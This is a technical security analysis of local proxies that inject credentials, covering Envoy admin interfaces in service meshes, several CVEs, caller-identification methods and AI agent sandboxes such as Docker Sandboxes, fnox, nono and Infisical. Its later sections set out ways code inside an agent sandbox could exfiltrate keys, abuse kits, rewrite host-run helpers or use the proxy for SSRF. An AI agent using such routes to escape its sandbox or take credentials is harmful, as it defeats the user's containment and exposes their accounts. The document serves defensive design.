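Finding 018 seems to deserve a higher rating under NCC Group's own definitions. The auditors scored its impact as low, which they defined as attackers gaining "small amounts of unauthorized information" or slightly slowing the system. They defined medium impact as denying access to a system or gaining significant internal technical information. Shutting down the proxy and reading its whole configuration fit the medium definition better. The auditors also made the finding one of five highlighted in their executive summary, although they had rated nine others more serious.

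A reasonable argument for "low" is that an attacker usually has to be inside the pod already. Somebody who controls the orders application can stop it from working, read the data it handles and send requests under its identity, so controlling its proxy adds little. This also helps explain why the auditors rated finding 022 as only informational, even though it includes obtaining a certificate. The application can already use that certificate through the outbound listener.

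This argument is weaker for two other callers, neither of which controls the application. An attacker who exploits an SSRF flaw may have no other way to learn about the cluster, and a compromised log shipper could cut the application off by stopping Envoy. The argument also doesn't hold for a proxy with API keys in its configuration, because a caller could copy a key that it could previously only use.

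Later ratings of similar flaws have been higher. *CVE-2025-24030*, in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), describes a flaw in Envoy Gateway, which runs Envoy as an entrance to a cluster. Before version 1.2.6, anyone with access to the cluster could read the proxy's configuration or shut it down. OSV's *Envoy Admin Interface Exposed through prometheus metrics endpoint* rates the flaw 7.1 out of 10, or high. The score reflects a low loss of confidentiality and a high loss of availability.

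The effects are almost the same as in finding 018, but many applications can depend on one gateway, and the attacker can be in any pod. The right rating therefore seems to depend on who can reach the interface and whom the proxy serves. "Low" is defensible only for a proxy that serves a single application and holds no secrets beyond its certificate.

### What Istio does now

Istio appears to leave the sidecar's admin interface on by default. Tetrate, which sells Istio products, and Jimmy Song both show how to open it on port 15000 in Istio's sample application. Their only step is to forward the port to the reader's own computer, and neither mentions having to turn the interface on. Pomerium's *Envoy Admin Interface* says that Pomerium, an access proxy built on Envoy, instead keeps the interface off unless the operator sets an address for it.

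Istio has meanwhile restricted access to a related interface, the debugging pages of its central control software. Any pod in a default cluster could read these pages, a problem the auditors rated medium. According to Istio's *Debug Endpoints*, callers now need a Kubernetes service account token or another valid credential by default. One of the ports still exempts requests from localhost.

This fits Istio's current position that there is "minimal security boundary between an application and its sidecar proxy", and that the application may be able to alter, stop or replace the proxy. Istio does defend the rule that a client may not bypass another pod's sidecar. In the orders example, Istio protects billing from callers that lack the orders certificate, but it doesn't stop other containers in the orders pod from misusing that certificate.

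That position is coherent for a mesh whose sidecars each serve one application, but it means that an operator who uses the same sidecar to inject an API key can't rely on Istio to control which containers use the key. For outgoing traffic that has to go through a proxy, Istio recommends an egress gateway, a separate proxy outside the pod, together with network rules that block every other way out. A container then can't get out by bypassing its sidecar. But the network rules apply to the whole pod, so they don't separate the log shipper from the application.

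### Exposing only part of the interface

Operators often want some of the admin interface, such as its statistics or a page that shows whether Envoy is ready. Contour, which uses Envoy to route traffic into a Kubernetes cluster, limits access to read-only functions. Contour's *Accessing the Envoy Administration Interface* lists 11 of them and says the aim is to stop people from shutting Envoy down or draining its traffic. One of the 11 is `config_dump`, so the restriction protects the proxy's availability but not any secrets left in its configuration.

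Viewing the interface can also put operators at risk, because it includes web pages. Istio 1.30.4 fixed a flaw, with a severity score of 7.4, that let an attacker plant a script in Envoy's statistics page. The script would run in the browser of an operator who opened the page. If the rest of the interface were available at the same address, the script could probably send the POST requests that change or stop the proxy.

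Some products put a small forwarding service in front of the interface, and that service can itself become a confused deputy. In Envoy Gateway, the port for collecting statistics was supposed to forward only requests for statistics, but an attacker could reach the rest of the interface by writing a path that began in the statistics section and then moved up out of it.

Kong Mesh, another service mesh built on Envoy, had moved the admin interface to a Unix socket by default, as the NCC auditors had suggested for Istio. But NVD's *CVE-2026-18673* (2026) describes how Kong Mesh's readiness service, which reports whether the proxy is working, forwarded nearly the whole interface from the socket to a port that other pods could reach without authentication. The service blocked the destructive functions, and private keys stayed hidden, which helps explain why Kong scored the flaw at only 5.3.

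Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-18673* (2026) lists versions from 2.14.0 up to, but not including, 2.14.2 as affected. In earlier release lines, the readiness service answered only readiness requests, and the fix restored that limit. The NCC auditors had recommended both a socket and a listener that authenticates requests. Kong Mesh had the socket, but its listener lacked authentication, which removed most of the socket's benefit.

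Envoy can now apply such limits itself, without a separate forwarding service. Its *1.37.0 (January 13, 2026)* release notes introduce `allow_paths`, a list of the admin paths that callers may use. Envoy answers requests for any other path with a 403 error. An operator who needs only a readiness check can allow that one path, which blocks shutdowns and configuration dumps.

The `allow_paths` list has to be narrow to be useful. Envoy's documentation suggests prefix matching for functions that take parameters, such as the statistics page, but a prefix also admits every other path that starts with it. An operator who adds `allow_paths` to an Istio sidecar should check which admin functions Istio's software uses, since blocking them could break monitoring or orderly shutdown.

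`allow_paths` restricts A the same way for every caller. If the operator allows `config_dump` so that a monitoring container can read it, the log shipper can read it too. The setting also has no effect on the outbound listener, which still sends the log shipper's requests using the orders certificate.

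## How can a local proxy tell which process is calling?

An operator can check callers in five ways: listening only on loopback, requiring a header, setting permissions on a socket file, looking up the connecting user through the operating system, or requiring a secret. The table lists these checks roughly from weakest to strongest and shows which callers get past each one when the operator uses it alone and has closed the listener to other machines.

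| Check | SSRF attacker who controls only a URL | Program running as another user | Program running as the application's user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loopback address | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| Required header | Excluded | Admitted | Admitted |
| Socket file permissions | Usually excluded | Excluded if the permissions are right | Admitted |
| Operating system's report of the user | Usually excluded | Excluded | Admitted |
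| Secret shown by the caller | Excluded | Excluded if it can't read the secret | Usually admitted |

### Loopback addresses

Listening only on loopback keeps out other machines. GitLab's *CVE-2020-15127* (2020) describes a vulnerability in Contour, which lacked this limit. A helper program next to Envoy would shut Envoy down on any GET request for `/shutdown`, without requiring a login. Some operators ran Envoy on the host network, where a pod uses the network address of its node (the machine it runs on). Anyone who could reach the node could then shut down Envoy, and an attacker who did this to every copy would cut off the cluster's incoming traffic.

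A loopback address does not block requests that start on the machine itself. Linkerd, a service mesh that puts its own proxy in each pod, had a shutdown endpoint on port 4191. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-40632 Detail* (2024), an attacker could exploit an SSRF flaw in the application to send a request to `localhost:4191/shutdown` and cause an outage. GCVE (2024) rates the Linkerd vulnerability low severity, at 3.7 out of 10. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation when it assessed the vulnerability in July 2024.

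The NVD entry suggests that Linkerd could require a token in a header and let operators set the token through an environment variable. Linkerd (2024) had already turned the endpoint off by default in version edge-24.6.2, released on 14 June 2024, a month before NVD published its entry. Buoyant, the company behind Linkerd, added an off switch to its commercial edition in July, according to Buoyant's *enterprise-2.15.5* (2024), and made "off" the default in version 2.16 in August. Operators can turn the endpoint back on, but the release notes mention no token for that case, so doing so probably brings the flaw back.

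Some programs had good reason to call the shutdown endpoint, because a batch job's proxy may keep running after the job finishes, and then the pod never ends. In *Breaking change in Linkerd 2.16.1 proxy. Shutdown endpoint is missing*, Jan described pods that sent a shutdown request to port 4191 as their main container exited. After the upgrade, the request returned a 404 error and some pods no longer terminated. A request from Jan's script and one forged by an attacker look the same on a loopback port, so Linkerd had to block both or allow both. The suggested token would have let the script through, but every such job would have needed a copy. Newer versions of Kubernetes can stop sidecars when a job ends, which has reduced the need for the endpoint (Buoyant, 2024).

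A program other than the application can send the forged request. *ISTIO-SECURITY-2026-003* (Istio, 2026) describes an SSRF flaw in Istio's central control software, CVE-2026-41413, scored 5.0 (moderate). Istio lets operators specify a web address for fetching the public keys that verify users' login tokens. Anyone allowed to create that setting could enter the address of a localhost port or a cloud provider's internal metadata service instead. The control software fetched the address and could pass the reply to Envoy proxies in their configuration. A container that could read its sidecar's configuration dump might then have seen the reply.

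According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-41413* (2026), Istio's first attempt to block such addresses missed a few code paths, and versions 1.28.6 and 1.29.2 contain a more robust fix. If Istio's own engineers could miss a path, the operator of a local proxy shouldn't count on every nearby program to filter the addresses it fetches, so the proxy needs its own check.

### A required header

Vault's proxy offers a simple check. If an operator sets `require_request_header` to true on a listener, every request must carry the header `X-Vault-Request: true`. According to HashiCorp, requests without it fail with status 412, "Precondition Failed". The setting is off by default and doesn't apply to listeners that serve only metrics. Vault Enterprise also uses 412 to report stale data, so an operator who sees that status should check for both causes.

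The header works against SSRF because the attacker usually controls only the address. In sheepwall's attack on the photo site, for example, the attacker supplied the link and the server composed the request. A server like that would not add `X-Vault-Request` when fetching a picture, so Vault's proxy would refuse the request before attaching its token. This would also block the earlier attack, in which an SSRF flaw limited to GET requests creates a database login. The setting would not protect a proxy behind an application that lets users add their own headers, as tools for testing web services often do.

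The header doesn't stop local programs, because its name and value are public and the same on every installation. HashiCorp's API documentation shows how to add it to a command typed by hand, and HashiCorp says Vault's command-line tool and software library always send it. A compromised log shipper that used either one would pass the check even if its author didn't know the check existed.

Amazon's cloud applies the same idea more strictly. Virtual machines there can get credentials from a metadata service at a fixed local address. In the service's second version, a caller must first send a PUT request for a session token, then include that token in a GET request. sysdesign-wiki, a collection of engineering notes, points out that an attacker using a typical SSRF flaw can't perform both steps. An ordinary local program can still get credentials this way, because the service gives a token to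 any caller that sends the correct request.

Turning the setting on should break little, since most of Vault's own clients already send the header. Programs that call the proxy with a general-purpose web client would need a one-line change. HashiCorp calls the setting "an additional layer of protection", which seems right if the operator also has other protections in place.

### Permissions on a socket file

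On Linux, a program needs write permission on a Unix socket's file to connect. This is the first check in the table that can distinguish one local program from another. Using a Unix socket also stops most SSRF attacks, because an ordinary web address specifies a host and port and can't specify a socket file. Fly.io, a hosting company that offers its internal API to customers' machines over a Unix socket, calls this arrangement "tricky to SSRF to" (quoted in sysdesign-wiki).

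Everything then depends on the file's permissions. According to the Linux manual page *unix*, a new socket starts with all permissions except those removed by the umask, a setting that each process inherits from whatever started it. The results for four common values are:

| Umask | Permissions on the new socket | Who can connect |
|---|---|---|
| 077 | 700 | The owner |
| 022 | 755 | The owner |
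| 002 | 775 | The owner and the file's group |
| 000 | 777 | Every user |

The administrator account, root, can connect in all four cases.

HashiCorp's example of a proxy "dedicated to a single application" sets no permissions on its socket, so its safety depends on the umask the proxy was started with. With 022, a common default, the example is safe, but the application can't connect if it runs as a different user from the proxy. Both easy fixes weaken security. Opening the socket to every user removes the check on who can connect. Running the application and the proxy as the same user lets the application read the proxy's files, possibly including a stored copy of the auto-auth token.

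Vault has settings that restrict access to a Unix socket by user and group. HashiCorp's *unix listener* describes three optional settings, `socket_mode`, `socket_user` and `socket_group`, which set the socket's permissions, owner and group and are empty by default. HashiCorp documents them for the Vault server, but Vault Proxy accepts the standard listener settings too. In the earlier example, the operator could run the proxy as its own user, set the socket's group to one that contains only the search service, and set the mode to 660. The proxy and the search service could then connect, but the billing service could not.

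Linux also applies the permissions of the directory that holds the socket. An operator can put the socket in a directory that only the right group can enter, as a second barrier in case the socket's own mode is wrong. According to the manual page, some other systems, such as older BSDs, ignore a socket's permissions, so portable programs shouldn't rely on them for security.

Linux also has abstract Unix sockets, which have a name but no file, so file permissions don't apply to them. Any process in the same network namespace can connect. In a pod, that means every container, so an abstract socket restricts callers no more than a loopback port does.

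Permissions are harder to use with containers because Linux compares user numbers, not names or container images. Two containers from different suppliers may both run as user 1000, and the file system normally treats them as the same user. But containers have separate file systems, so a container can open a socket file only if the file's directory is mounted in it. In the orders pod, the operator could mount that directory in the orders application's container but not in the log shipper's. This would exclude the log shipper whatever its user number, which neither loopback nor a header can do.

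### Cilium's open socket

Advisers often recommend replacing an exposed local port with a Unix socket. The NCC auditors suggested one for Istio's admin interface, and Kong Mesh adopted one. Cilium also used a Unix socket, but its permissions allowed anyone to connect.

Cilium, a Kubernetes networking product, uses Envoy for its layer 7 features, which inspect the content of web requests as well as their addresses. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-49445 Detail* (2026), enabling these features created a world-accessible file, `admin.sock`, on the cluster's nodes. An attacker on a node could connect to it and use Envoy's admin interface to expose TLS secrets, disrupt the cluster's traffic or terminate Envoy. GitLab adds that the effects depend on the cluster's configuration, and that the flaw exists whether Envoy runs inside Cilium's process or separately.

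The flaw affects all versions before 1.17.14, versions 1.18.0 to 1.18.7, and versions 1.19.0 and 1.19.1. Cilium fixed it in 1.17.14, 1.18.8 and 1.19.2.

NVD lists the cause as incorrect permissions on a critical resource, while GitLab lists it as missing authorisation. Both descriptions fit, because Envoy's admin interface has no login, so only the file's permissions could have kept a caller out. Cilium had an earlier flaw of this kind, listed in Go's vulnerability database as CVE-2022-29178, in which access to a Unix socket could let an attacker gain higher privileges.

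GitHub's advisory scored the 2026 flaw at 9.2, or critical, and NVD's analysts gave it 8.8, or high, according to the security firm Wiz. That is a long way from Linkerd's 3.7, or from the "low" that the NCC auditors gave to Envoy's admin interface inside a single Istio pod. The scores for Linkerd and Cilium both come from a standard formula, CVSS, which combines separate judgements about the attack and its effects:

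| Judgement | Linkerd | Cilium |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker starts | Across the network | On the machine |
| Difficulty of the attack | High | Low |
| Harm beyond the flawed component | No | Yes |
| Loss of confidentiality | None | High |
| Loss of integrity | None | Low |
| Loss of availability | Low | High |
| Score | 3.7 | 9.2 |

Linkerd's flaw is worse in only one row, because the attacker can be anywhere on the network. But that attacker needs an application that already has an SSRF flaw, and can only stop one pod's proxy. Cilium's attacker needs only an ordinary process on the node, and gets the whole admin interface of a proxy that handles traffic for many pods. The attack can therefore affect applications that have no flaw themselves and no connection with the attacker.

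Most of the gap in scores comes from the ease of the attack and the size of the losses, rather than from the row for harm beyond the flawed component. If only that row's judgement were reversed, the formula would give Cilium 8.0. The losses are large partly because the proxy is shared.

Linkerd's "low" loss of availability is debatable, because a proxy shutdown counts as a high loss in the Envoy Gateway flaw's score. Rated the same way, Linkerd would score 5.9, or medium. The difference between a proxy that serves one pod and one that serves a node would still be clear, but narrower than in the published scores.

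Cilium's rating also assumes the attacker is already on the node. A container can normally access only its own files, so a compromised application in an ordinary pod probably couldn't open `admin.sock` unless someone had mounted the node's directory into the pod. Operators sometimes mount such directories, particularly for monitoring tools.

### Asking the operating system who connected

File permissions control who may connect to a Unix socket, but they don't identify which permitted user has connected. On Linux, the proxy can get this from the kernel by reading the `SO_PEERCRED` option on an accepted connection, which returns the process ID, user ID and group ID of the process at the other end. The kernel fills in these values when the caller connects, so an ordinary caller can't fake them as it could fake a header.

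Bernstein's *Secure interprocess communication* explains why a program may need to identify its callers, using the example of a background service that accepts files from local users and has to determine who submitted each one. The most popular method at the time was to have users run a small "setuid" program that had the service's privileges. Such a program has to defend itself against nearly everything its user controls, including its arguments, open files and time limits, and Bernstein blames the method for a huge number of security holes. Hardy's compiler was a program of the same general kind. Bernstein instead proposes a socket that any user can write to, with the service getting each caller's user ID from the kernel.

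That socket has the same permissions as Cilium's `admin.sock`. It is safe in Bernstein's design because the service checks each caller after accepting the connection, which Envoy's admin interface does not do.

A credential-injecting proxy could use the kernel's report to give callers different rights, which turns A into A(*c*) in the first section's formula. For example, it could let user 1001 read the orders secrets and user 1002 read the billing secrets. It could also log the user number, which would fill the gap investigators face in Vault's logs. Vault's socket settings cover only the address, mode, owner and group, so an operator can't set per-user rules there.

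The report has limits of its own:

- It works only for Unix sockets. A proxy that listens on a loopback port can't use it.
- It describes the process that opened the connection. That process can hand the open connection to another one, and the kernel will still report the first.
- The process number is a weak form of identification. If the caller exits, Linux can give its number to a new process before the proxy has looked up what the number refers to.

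Bernstein objects to interfaces, such as one in NetBSD, that don't identify the caller until it has sent some data, because an unauthorised user can open connections, send nothing, and fill the queue. `SO_PEERCRED` is available as soon as the caller connects, so a proxy can close unauthorised connections immediately.

### A secret shown by the caller

A proxy can also require each caller to present a secret that other programs don't have. This works on a loopback port as well as a Unix socket, and it can distinguish callers that share a user ID, as long as they can't read each other's secrets.

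Vault's TCP listener can use certificates to tell which process is calling. HashiCorp's *tcp Listener* describes a setting, `tls_require_and_verify_client_cert`, that requires every caller to present one. A caller must also prove that it holds the matching private key, so copying the certificate alone isn't enough. The setting is off by default, in which case Vault asks for a certificate but accepts callers that have none.

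An operator who turns on client certificate checking should also set `tls_client_ca_file`, which names the certificate authority Vault should accept. Otherwise Vault accepts certificates from every authority the machine trusts, and an unrelated program with a certificate from any of them might pass. Even with a private authority, the check appears to establish only that the authority issued the certificate, so a company that uses one authority for all its services would admit all of them.

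This approach requires the application to hold a secret, which the operator installed the proxy to avoid. But the new secret is much less useful to a thief. A stolen database password may work from anywhere that can reach the database, while a stolen key for a loopback listener works only from the same machine or pod and gives access only to what the proxy allows. Some AI agent products use session tokens for this reason. The approach is still inconvenient, because somebody has to deliver the secret to the right program, keep it from the others and replace it when it expires.

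The NCC auditors proposed a secret for Istio's sidecars, but delivery was also the hard part there, because people who deploy pods could have read the secret. An operator can more easily hide a secret from a neighbouring container, by mounting the secret's file in one container only.

Vault's default setting applies a strict form of the same check by requiring each caller to have its own Vault token, so the proxy saves the application very little work.

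### One proxy for everyone, or one each?

A proxy that serves one application only has to check whether the caller is that application, but a shared proxy has to work out which application is calling and apply the right rules. Vault Proxy can't apply different rules to each caller when it lends its token, because it attaches the same auto-auth token for all of them. Knowing the caller's user ID would improve its log but would not change what Vault permits.

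Socket permissions, by contrast, are enough for a dedicated proxy. In the Vault example, the best arrangement gave each of the four services its own proxy and Vault role, and required that each service could reach only its own listener. The operator can achieve this by running the services as four different users and giving each proxy a socket that only the matching user can open. An attacker who takes over the search service then runs as the search user and cannot connect to the other three sockets.

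Giving each service its own proxy means more processes to run and update, and more roles to maintain. For four services, this is a modest amount of extra work. For 40 services on one machine, an operator might reasonably prefer a shared proxy that identifies its callers and holds a separate credential for each. But that proxy would be a more attractive target, because an attacker who found a flaw in it, or an access path left open as in Cilium, could reach all 40 services' credentials.

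### Programs that run as the same user

If the four services all ran as one user, `app`, the four sockets wouldn't help the proxy tell them apart. Every service could open every socket, and the kernel would report the same user ID each time. The manual page for OpenSSH's key-holding helper, *ssh-agent(1)*, similarly warns that root and the owner's other programs can easily misuse the helper's socket, though other ordinary users can't open it.

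A secret is only limited help in identifying the caller, because a program can usually read its own user's files, including the key files of that user's other programs. On Linux, it can often also read the environment variables of the user's other processes, and sometimes their memory. Separate containers reduce this exposure, since each normally has access only to its own files and processes, but they don't protect programs in the same container from each other.

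Linux can attach security labels to processes, and a proxy can get the caller's label from the kernel with the `SO_PEERSEC` socket option. Two programs with the same user ID can have different labels, so the proxy can use the labels to tell them apart. This works only if an administrator has written a policy that gives the programs different labels. By default, a program often inherits the label of the process that started it.

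A proxy could instead use the process ID to look up which program file the caller is running, and accept only approved files. But another program with the same user ID could start an approved program and give it instructions. If the approved program is a general tool such as a web client, the attacker can make it send any request. Scripts are even harder to tell apart, because Linux reports the Python interpreter as the program file for every Python script.

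## How do AI agent sandboxes add credentials, and who can reach their proxies?

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses the programs inside it can use. An AI agent that writes code also installs packages, runs tests and starts command-line tools in its sandbox, and these programs usually share one user ID. A proxy therefore can't rely on file permissions or the user ID reported by the kernel to distinguish the agent from a package it has just installed.

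Several products keep the real credentials in a proxy outside the sandbox and give the AI agent placeholders, which are dummy values for programs that expect a secret. These products include Docker Sandboxes, from the company behind Docker containers; nono, an open-source sandbox; Agent Proxy, from the secrets manager company Infisical; and fnox, a command-line tool for managing secrets that can also run a proxy.

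### One HTTPS request, step by step

Suppose an AI agent needs to read a repository on GitHub. fnox's *Credential proxy* gives an example rule that allows the secret `GITHUB_TOKEN` to go to `api.github.com` in the `Authorization` header. When the user launches the agent through fnox, fnox loads the real token into its own memory and starts a proxy on loopback. It also creates a temporary certificate authority, an issuer of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The agent starts with a placeholder in `GITHUB_TOKEN` and environment variables that configure programs to use the proxy and accept its certificates.

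A request to GitHub then goes through six steps:

1. The AI agent runs a program such as curl, which puts the placeholder in the `Authorization` header. The program reads the proxy's address and password from the variable `HTTPS_PROXY`, connects, and asks for a tunnel to `api.github.com`.
2. fnox checks the password.
3. An ordinary proxy would now pass encrypted data to GitHub without being able to read it. fnox instead presents its own certificate for `api.github.com`, signed by the temporary authority. The program accepts it, so the encrypted connection ends at the proxy and fnox can read the request.
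4. fnox compares the request with its rules, which can also restrict the method and path.
5. fnox opens a second encrypted connection, to the real GitHub, and verifies GitHub's certificate. It replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
6. GitHub accepts the token and replies. If the reply repeats the token, fnox changes it back to the placeholder before the program receives it.

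A program that ignores `HTTPS_PROXY` connects directly to GitHub unless something blocks it. GitHub then receives the placeholder, which is useless as a credential.

Substitution works only for credentials sent in the request. With some Amazon cloud credentials, a program uses the secret to compute a signature and sends that instead, so the proxy has no placeholder to replace. fnox can't inject these credentials.

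nono has a method that needs no substitute certificate. In version 0.52.1 of its proxy, according to nono's documentation, a program can send an unencrypted request to the proxy's loopback port, with the service's name at the start of the path. nono adds the real key and forwards the request to the service. The user has to point the program at this local address instead of the service's usual one. If the program asks for an ordinary encrypted tunnel instead, nono checks the destination but can't add a key, because the encryption runs all the way to the service.

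If a proxy issues certificates, its authority's private key needs as much protection as the credentials, because anyone who holds it can impersonate any website to programs that accept the authority. fnox never writes the key to disk. Infisical also creates a new authority for each run on Linux, but on macOS it keeps one permanently. Infisical's *Local Agent Proxy* explains that `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, and most tools written in Go ignore the environment variables and use the operating system's list of authorities. Infisical therefore adds its authority to the user's login keychain. It stores the private key in a directory that the sandbox blocks. The user's ordinary programs may then accept that authority too, so a stolen key could endanger more than the AI agent's traffic.

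### Constant and generated placeholders

Some programs won't start without a value where the key should be, but any placeholder will work. Whether the placeholder also restricts callers depends on how the proxy adds the credential.

For its standard services, Docker's proxy overwrites the authentication header on every HTTPS request to the service's domains, whatever value the program had, so it doesn't look for a placeholder. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a value, `proxy-managed`, which is the same in every sandbox. A malicious script can send a request to `api.github.com` without reading `GITHUB_TOKEN`, and the proxy will add the user's credential. Infisical has a similar option, in which the proxy sets the header itself and the AI agent needs no placeholder.

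A proxy that replaces placeholders is slightly stricter, because the caller has to send the right one. fnox generates a new placeholder for each session, unless the user fixes one to suit a library that checks the format. Docker generates placeholders for "custom secrets", an experimental feature for services that don't fit its standard method. A random placeholder thus works as a session token, but a weak one, because programs in the sandbox normally inherit it in their environment.

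Replacing a placeholder can expose the real key if the proxy does it in the wrong part of the request. According to Docker's *Manage credentials* documentation in August, the proxy replaced a custom placeholder anywhere it appeared. If the service lets users post public comments, a malicious script could post one containing the placeholder. The proxy would replace it with the real key, and the attacker could read the key on the website. By December, Docker had limited replacement to chosen headers on HTTPS requests. fnox replaces a placeholder in only one header or query parameter per rule, and never in the body or path.

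A service can also return a key by accident, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers. fnox redacts real values from replies, and Vault's proxy redacts its own token from certain replies. Docker masks custom secrets, including copies in some common encodings, but warns that it can miss a secret split across several fields. It does this only when it has inserted a custom secret, and it doesn't mask the keys for its standard services, such as GitHub and OpenAI.

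### Who can call each proxy

The proxies differ most in how they decide whether to serve a caller:

| Product | Where the proxy runs | How the sandbox reaches it | What the caller must show | Placeholder | Who can use a secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | On the host | The proxy intercepts outgoing web requests | Nothing, if the request comes from the sandbox | Constant, or generated for custom secrets | All sandboxes by default, or one |
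| nono | On the host | Loopback port | Session token | New for each tool call | The session or tools named in a profile |
| Infisical, local | On the host | Loopback port on macOS, Unix socket on Linux | No Infisical token | Dummy value, or none if the proxy sets the header | One run |
| Infisical, shared | On a separate machine | Network port | The AI agent's identity token | Dummy value, or none if the proxy sets the header | AI agents with permission for the service |
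| fnox | On the host | Loopback port | Session password | Generated for each session, or fixed by the user | One session |

Any local program can connect to a proxy on loopback, so nono generates a random 256-bit token for each session and requires it in a header. It compares tokens in constant time, so an attacker can't work out the token piece by piece from how long the proxy takes to reply.

fnox puts its password in the proxy's web address, and ordinary programs send it without any change to their code. In fnox's tests on Linux, curl, wget, Python, Node and Go all sent it with their first request, while git sent it when the proxy asked. This password and nono's token each work only with that session's proxy. But fnox warns that the password stops only other users' programs. A program running as the same user can read it from the AI agent's environment.

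Infisical's local mode relies on the sandbox. On Linux, the AI agent has no network interface and reaches the proxy through a socket in a directory that only the user can enter. On macOS, the sandbox lets the agent connect only to the proxy's loopback port, but it doesn't restrict who else can reach that port. Infisical doesn't mention a password for the port, so whether another user's program on the same Mac can use the credentials through the proxy is worth testing.

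In the shared mode, one proxy serves many AI agents on other machines. Infisical's *Standalone Agent Proxy* explains that every request must carry a short-lived token identifying the AI agent. The proxy returns status 407 if the token is missing and 403 if it is invalid or expired. If the token is valid, the proxy applies only the credentials that the agent's identity may use. In the first section's formula, A becomes A(*c*), where *c* is the AI agent's identity. A Vault Proxy that adds its own token to requests can't restrict credentials by agent identity in this way.

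The identity token is more useful to a thief than fnox's password because it works from any machine that can reach Infisical or the proxy. Infisical also places the token in the AI agent's environment as `INFISICAL_TOKEN` so that the agent can run Infisical's own commands. To limit the damage from theft, Infisical recommends giving the identity only the "Proxy" permission, which lets it send requests through the proxy but not read secrets. The launcher also refuses to start if the agent can read a secret that the proxy is supposed to hide, unless the user overrides this check.

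Revoking access can take up to a minute, because the proxy rechecks permissions every 60 seconds by default. A misbehaving AI agent could do a lot in that time, but shortening the interval increases the load on Infisical's server.

Infisical's product names are easy to confuse. Its launch announcement, *Agent Proxy*, describes Agent Proxy as the successor to Agent Vault, an open-source proxy that the company had released in April. By November, Infisical's *Agent Vault* described a commercial preview under the older name, which is unrelated to HashiCorp's Vault Agent. The preview's session tokens expire on a schedule that the operator sets, and the operator can revoke them. According to Infisical, the operator can also set a token's lifetime to "never", and the session then ends only if the token is revoked.

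### Whose credential wins in Docker Sandboxes

A program in a Docker sandbox may send a credential of its own. For a standard service with a stored key, the result depends on whether the program uses encryption:

| Request | Caller sends no credential | Caller sends its own credential |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | The proxy adds the stored credential | The stored credential wins |
| Plain HTTP | The request goes on without a credential | The caller's credential wins |

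Docker's proxy behaves like Vault's `"force"` setting over HTTPS and like Vault's default over plain HTTP. In Vault, the operator chooses between these rules in the configuration. In Docker Sandboxes, the caller can switch between them by changing `https` to `http` in the address, if the network policy and the service both allow it.

Switching from HTTPS to plain HTTP doesn't give the caller the stored credential. Docker sensibly never adds it to a plain HTTP request, which anyone on the network path could read. But Docker also doesn't remove credentials that the program supplies. If a user has put a real key in the sandbox, which Docker advises against, a program could send that key across the network unencrypted. A malicious program could also use an attacker's key to upload files to the attacker's account. Docker tends to prevent this over HTTPS by overwriting the supplied credential,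 but not over plain HTTP. Most large services require HTTPS, so this gap probably matters more for internal ones.

fnox avoids the problem by refusing plain HTTP requests. Infisical's shared proxy does the opposite and adds credentials to them, which is useful for internal services without encryption. Infisical tells operators to keep such services inside the same trusted network as the proxy. The credential is then only as safe as that network.

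Docker uses "kits", packages of settings that add an AI agent or a service to a sandbox. A kit lists the domains that should receive a credential, and users have to approve this for kits that don't ship with the product. If the approval rules block authentication for a request, the proxy withholds its own credential and also removes the caller's authentication headers, which none of Vault's three settings does.

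A kit can also put real credentials in the sandbox. Some AI agents log in through OAuth, where the user signs in and the service issues a token. Docker's proxy normally keeps that token on the host and gives the sandbox a dummy value. If the kit sets `passthrough: true`, the real token enters the sandbox, where a program that can read it can copy it and escape the proxy's rules. Users should check for this setting before they run somebody else's kit.

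Kits need scrutiny because they specify where the proxy sends secrets. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a flaw that let a kit send a developer's real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key to an attacker after the developer had approved the kit once. Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0. A placeholder didn't protect the key, because the flaw affected the choice of destination and the proxy has to send the real key to the destination chosen.

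### One secret for every sandbox

Docker makes the secrets for its standard services available to all of a user's sandboxes by default. If a developer stores a GitHub token for a private project, then opens a second sandbox to try unfamiliar code, that code can use the same token and can read or change the private project if the token allows it. The developer can prevent this by adding `--sandbox` and a name when storing the secret. This takes little effort because Docker's proxy can evidently identify which sandbox a request came from.

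The default has become riskier in one respect. In August, according to Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools*, a new global secret reached only sandboxes created afterwards. According to Docker's December documentation, a new global secret takes effect in existing sandboxes without a restart. This is convenient when a key changes, but a program already running in an old sandbox can gain access to a service as soon as the user stores a key for it.

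In Docker, a secret for one sandbox takes precedence over a global secret for the same service. If the developer gives the second sandbox a read-only token and later removes it to cut off access, Docker goes back to using the global secret, which could give the sandbox more authority than before. To cut off access, the developer would have to remove the global secret too or block the service's domains.

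Docker is more cautious with registry credentials, which give access to private stores of container images. By default, the host uses these credentials to download images, and programs in the sandbox can't use them.

fnox and Infisical's local mode start a new proxy for each run, so the secrets available depend on the rules or folder that the user selected for that run. fnox can also request a short-lived credential when a program first needs it, and revoke it when the AI agent exits if the service supports that. A program left over from an earlier run then has neither a working proxy nor a valid credential.

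### Ways around the proxy

Hiding a key in a proxy protects it only if programs in the sandbox can't get it from somewhere else. Without a sandbox, a program running as the user can read fnox's configuration or run `fnox get` to retrieve the secret. fnox's optional sandbox blocks every connection except the one to the proxy and hides the usual places for credentials, such as `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`. It leaves most other files readable, so a password stored in an unusual place would still be exposed.

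Infisical turns its local sandbox on by default. On Linux machines that can't give the AI agent a private network, Infisical shows a warning and shares the host's network with the agent. A program that ignores the proxy settings can then connect to the internet directly. The program still can't read the stored keys, but the proxy doesn't control or log what the program sends.

A program in the sandbox may also be able to change something that the host will run later. Docker can fetch a secret by running a command on the host, such as `gh auth token`. If the command used a helper script in the project's directory, the sandboxed program could rewrite the script, and the host would run the new version with the user's full authority. Docker tells users to keep such helpers outside any directory the sandbox can write to. For the same reason, fnox's sandbox gives read-only access to git hooks,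 which are scripts that git runs automatically.

The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so a sandboxed program could use it to reach forbidden addresses. For example, a program that can't reach the host's loopback could use an SSRF attack to make the proxy connect to an Envoy admin interface there. fnox blocks loopback and private addresses unless the user allows them. It also connects only to the addresses it has checked, so an attacker can't pass the check with a public address and then point the same domain name at a private one. nono always blocks cloud metadata services but allows private addresses because companies use them for internal services.

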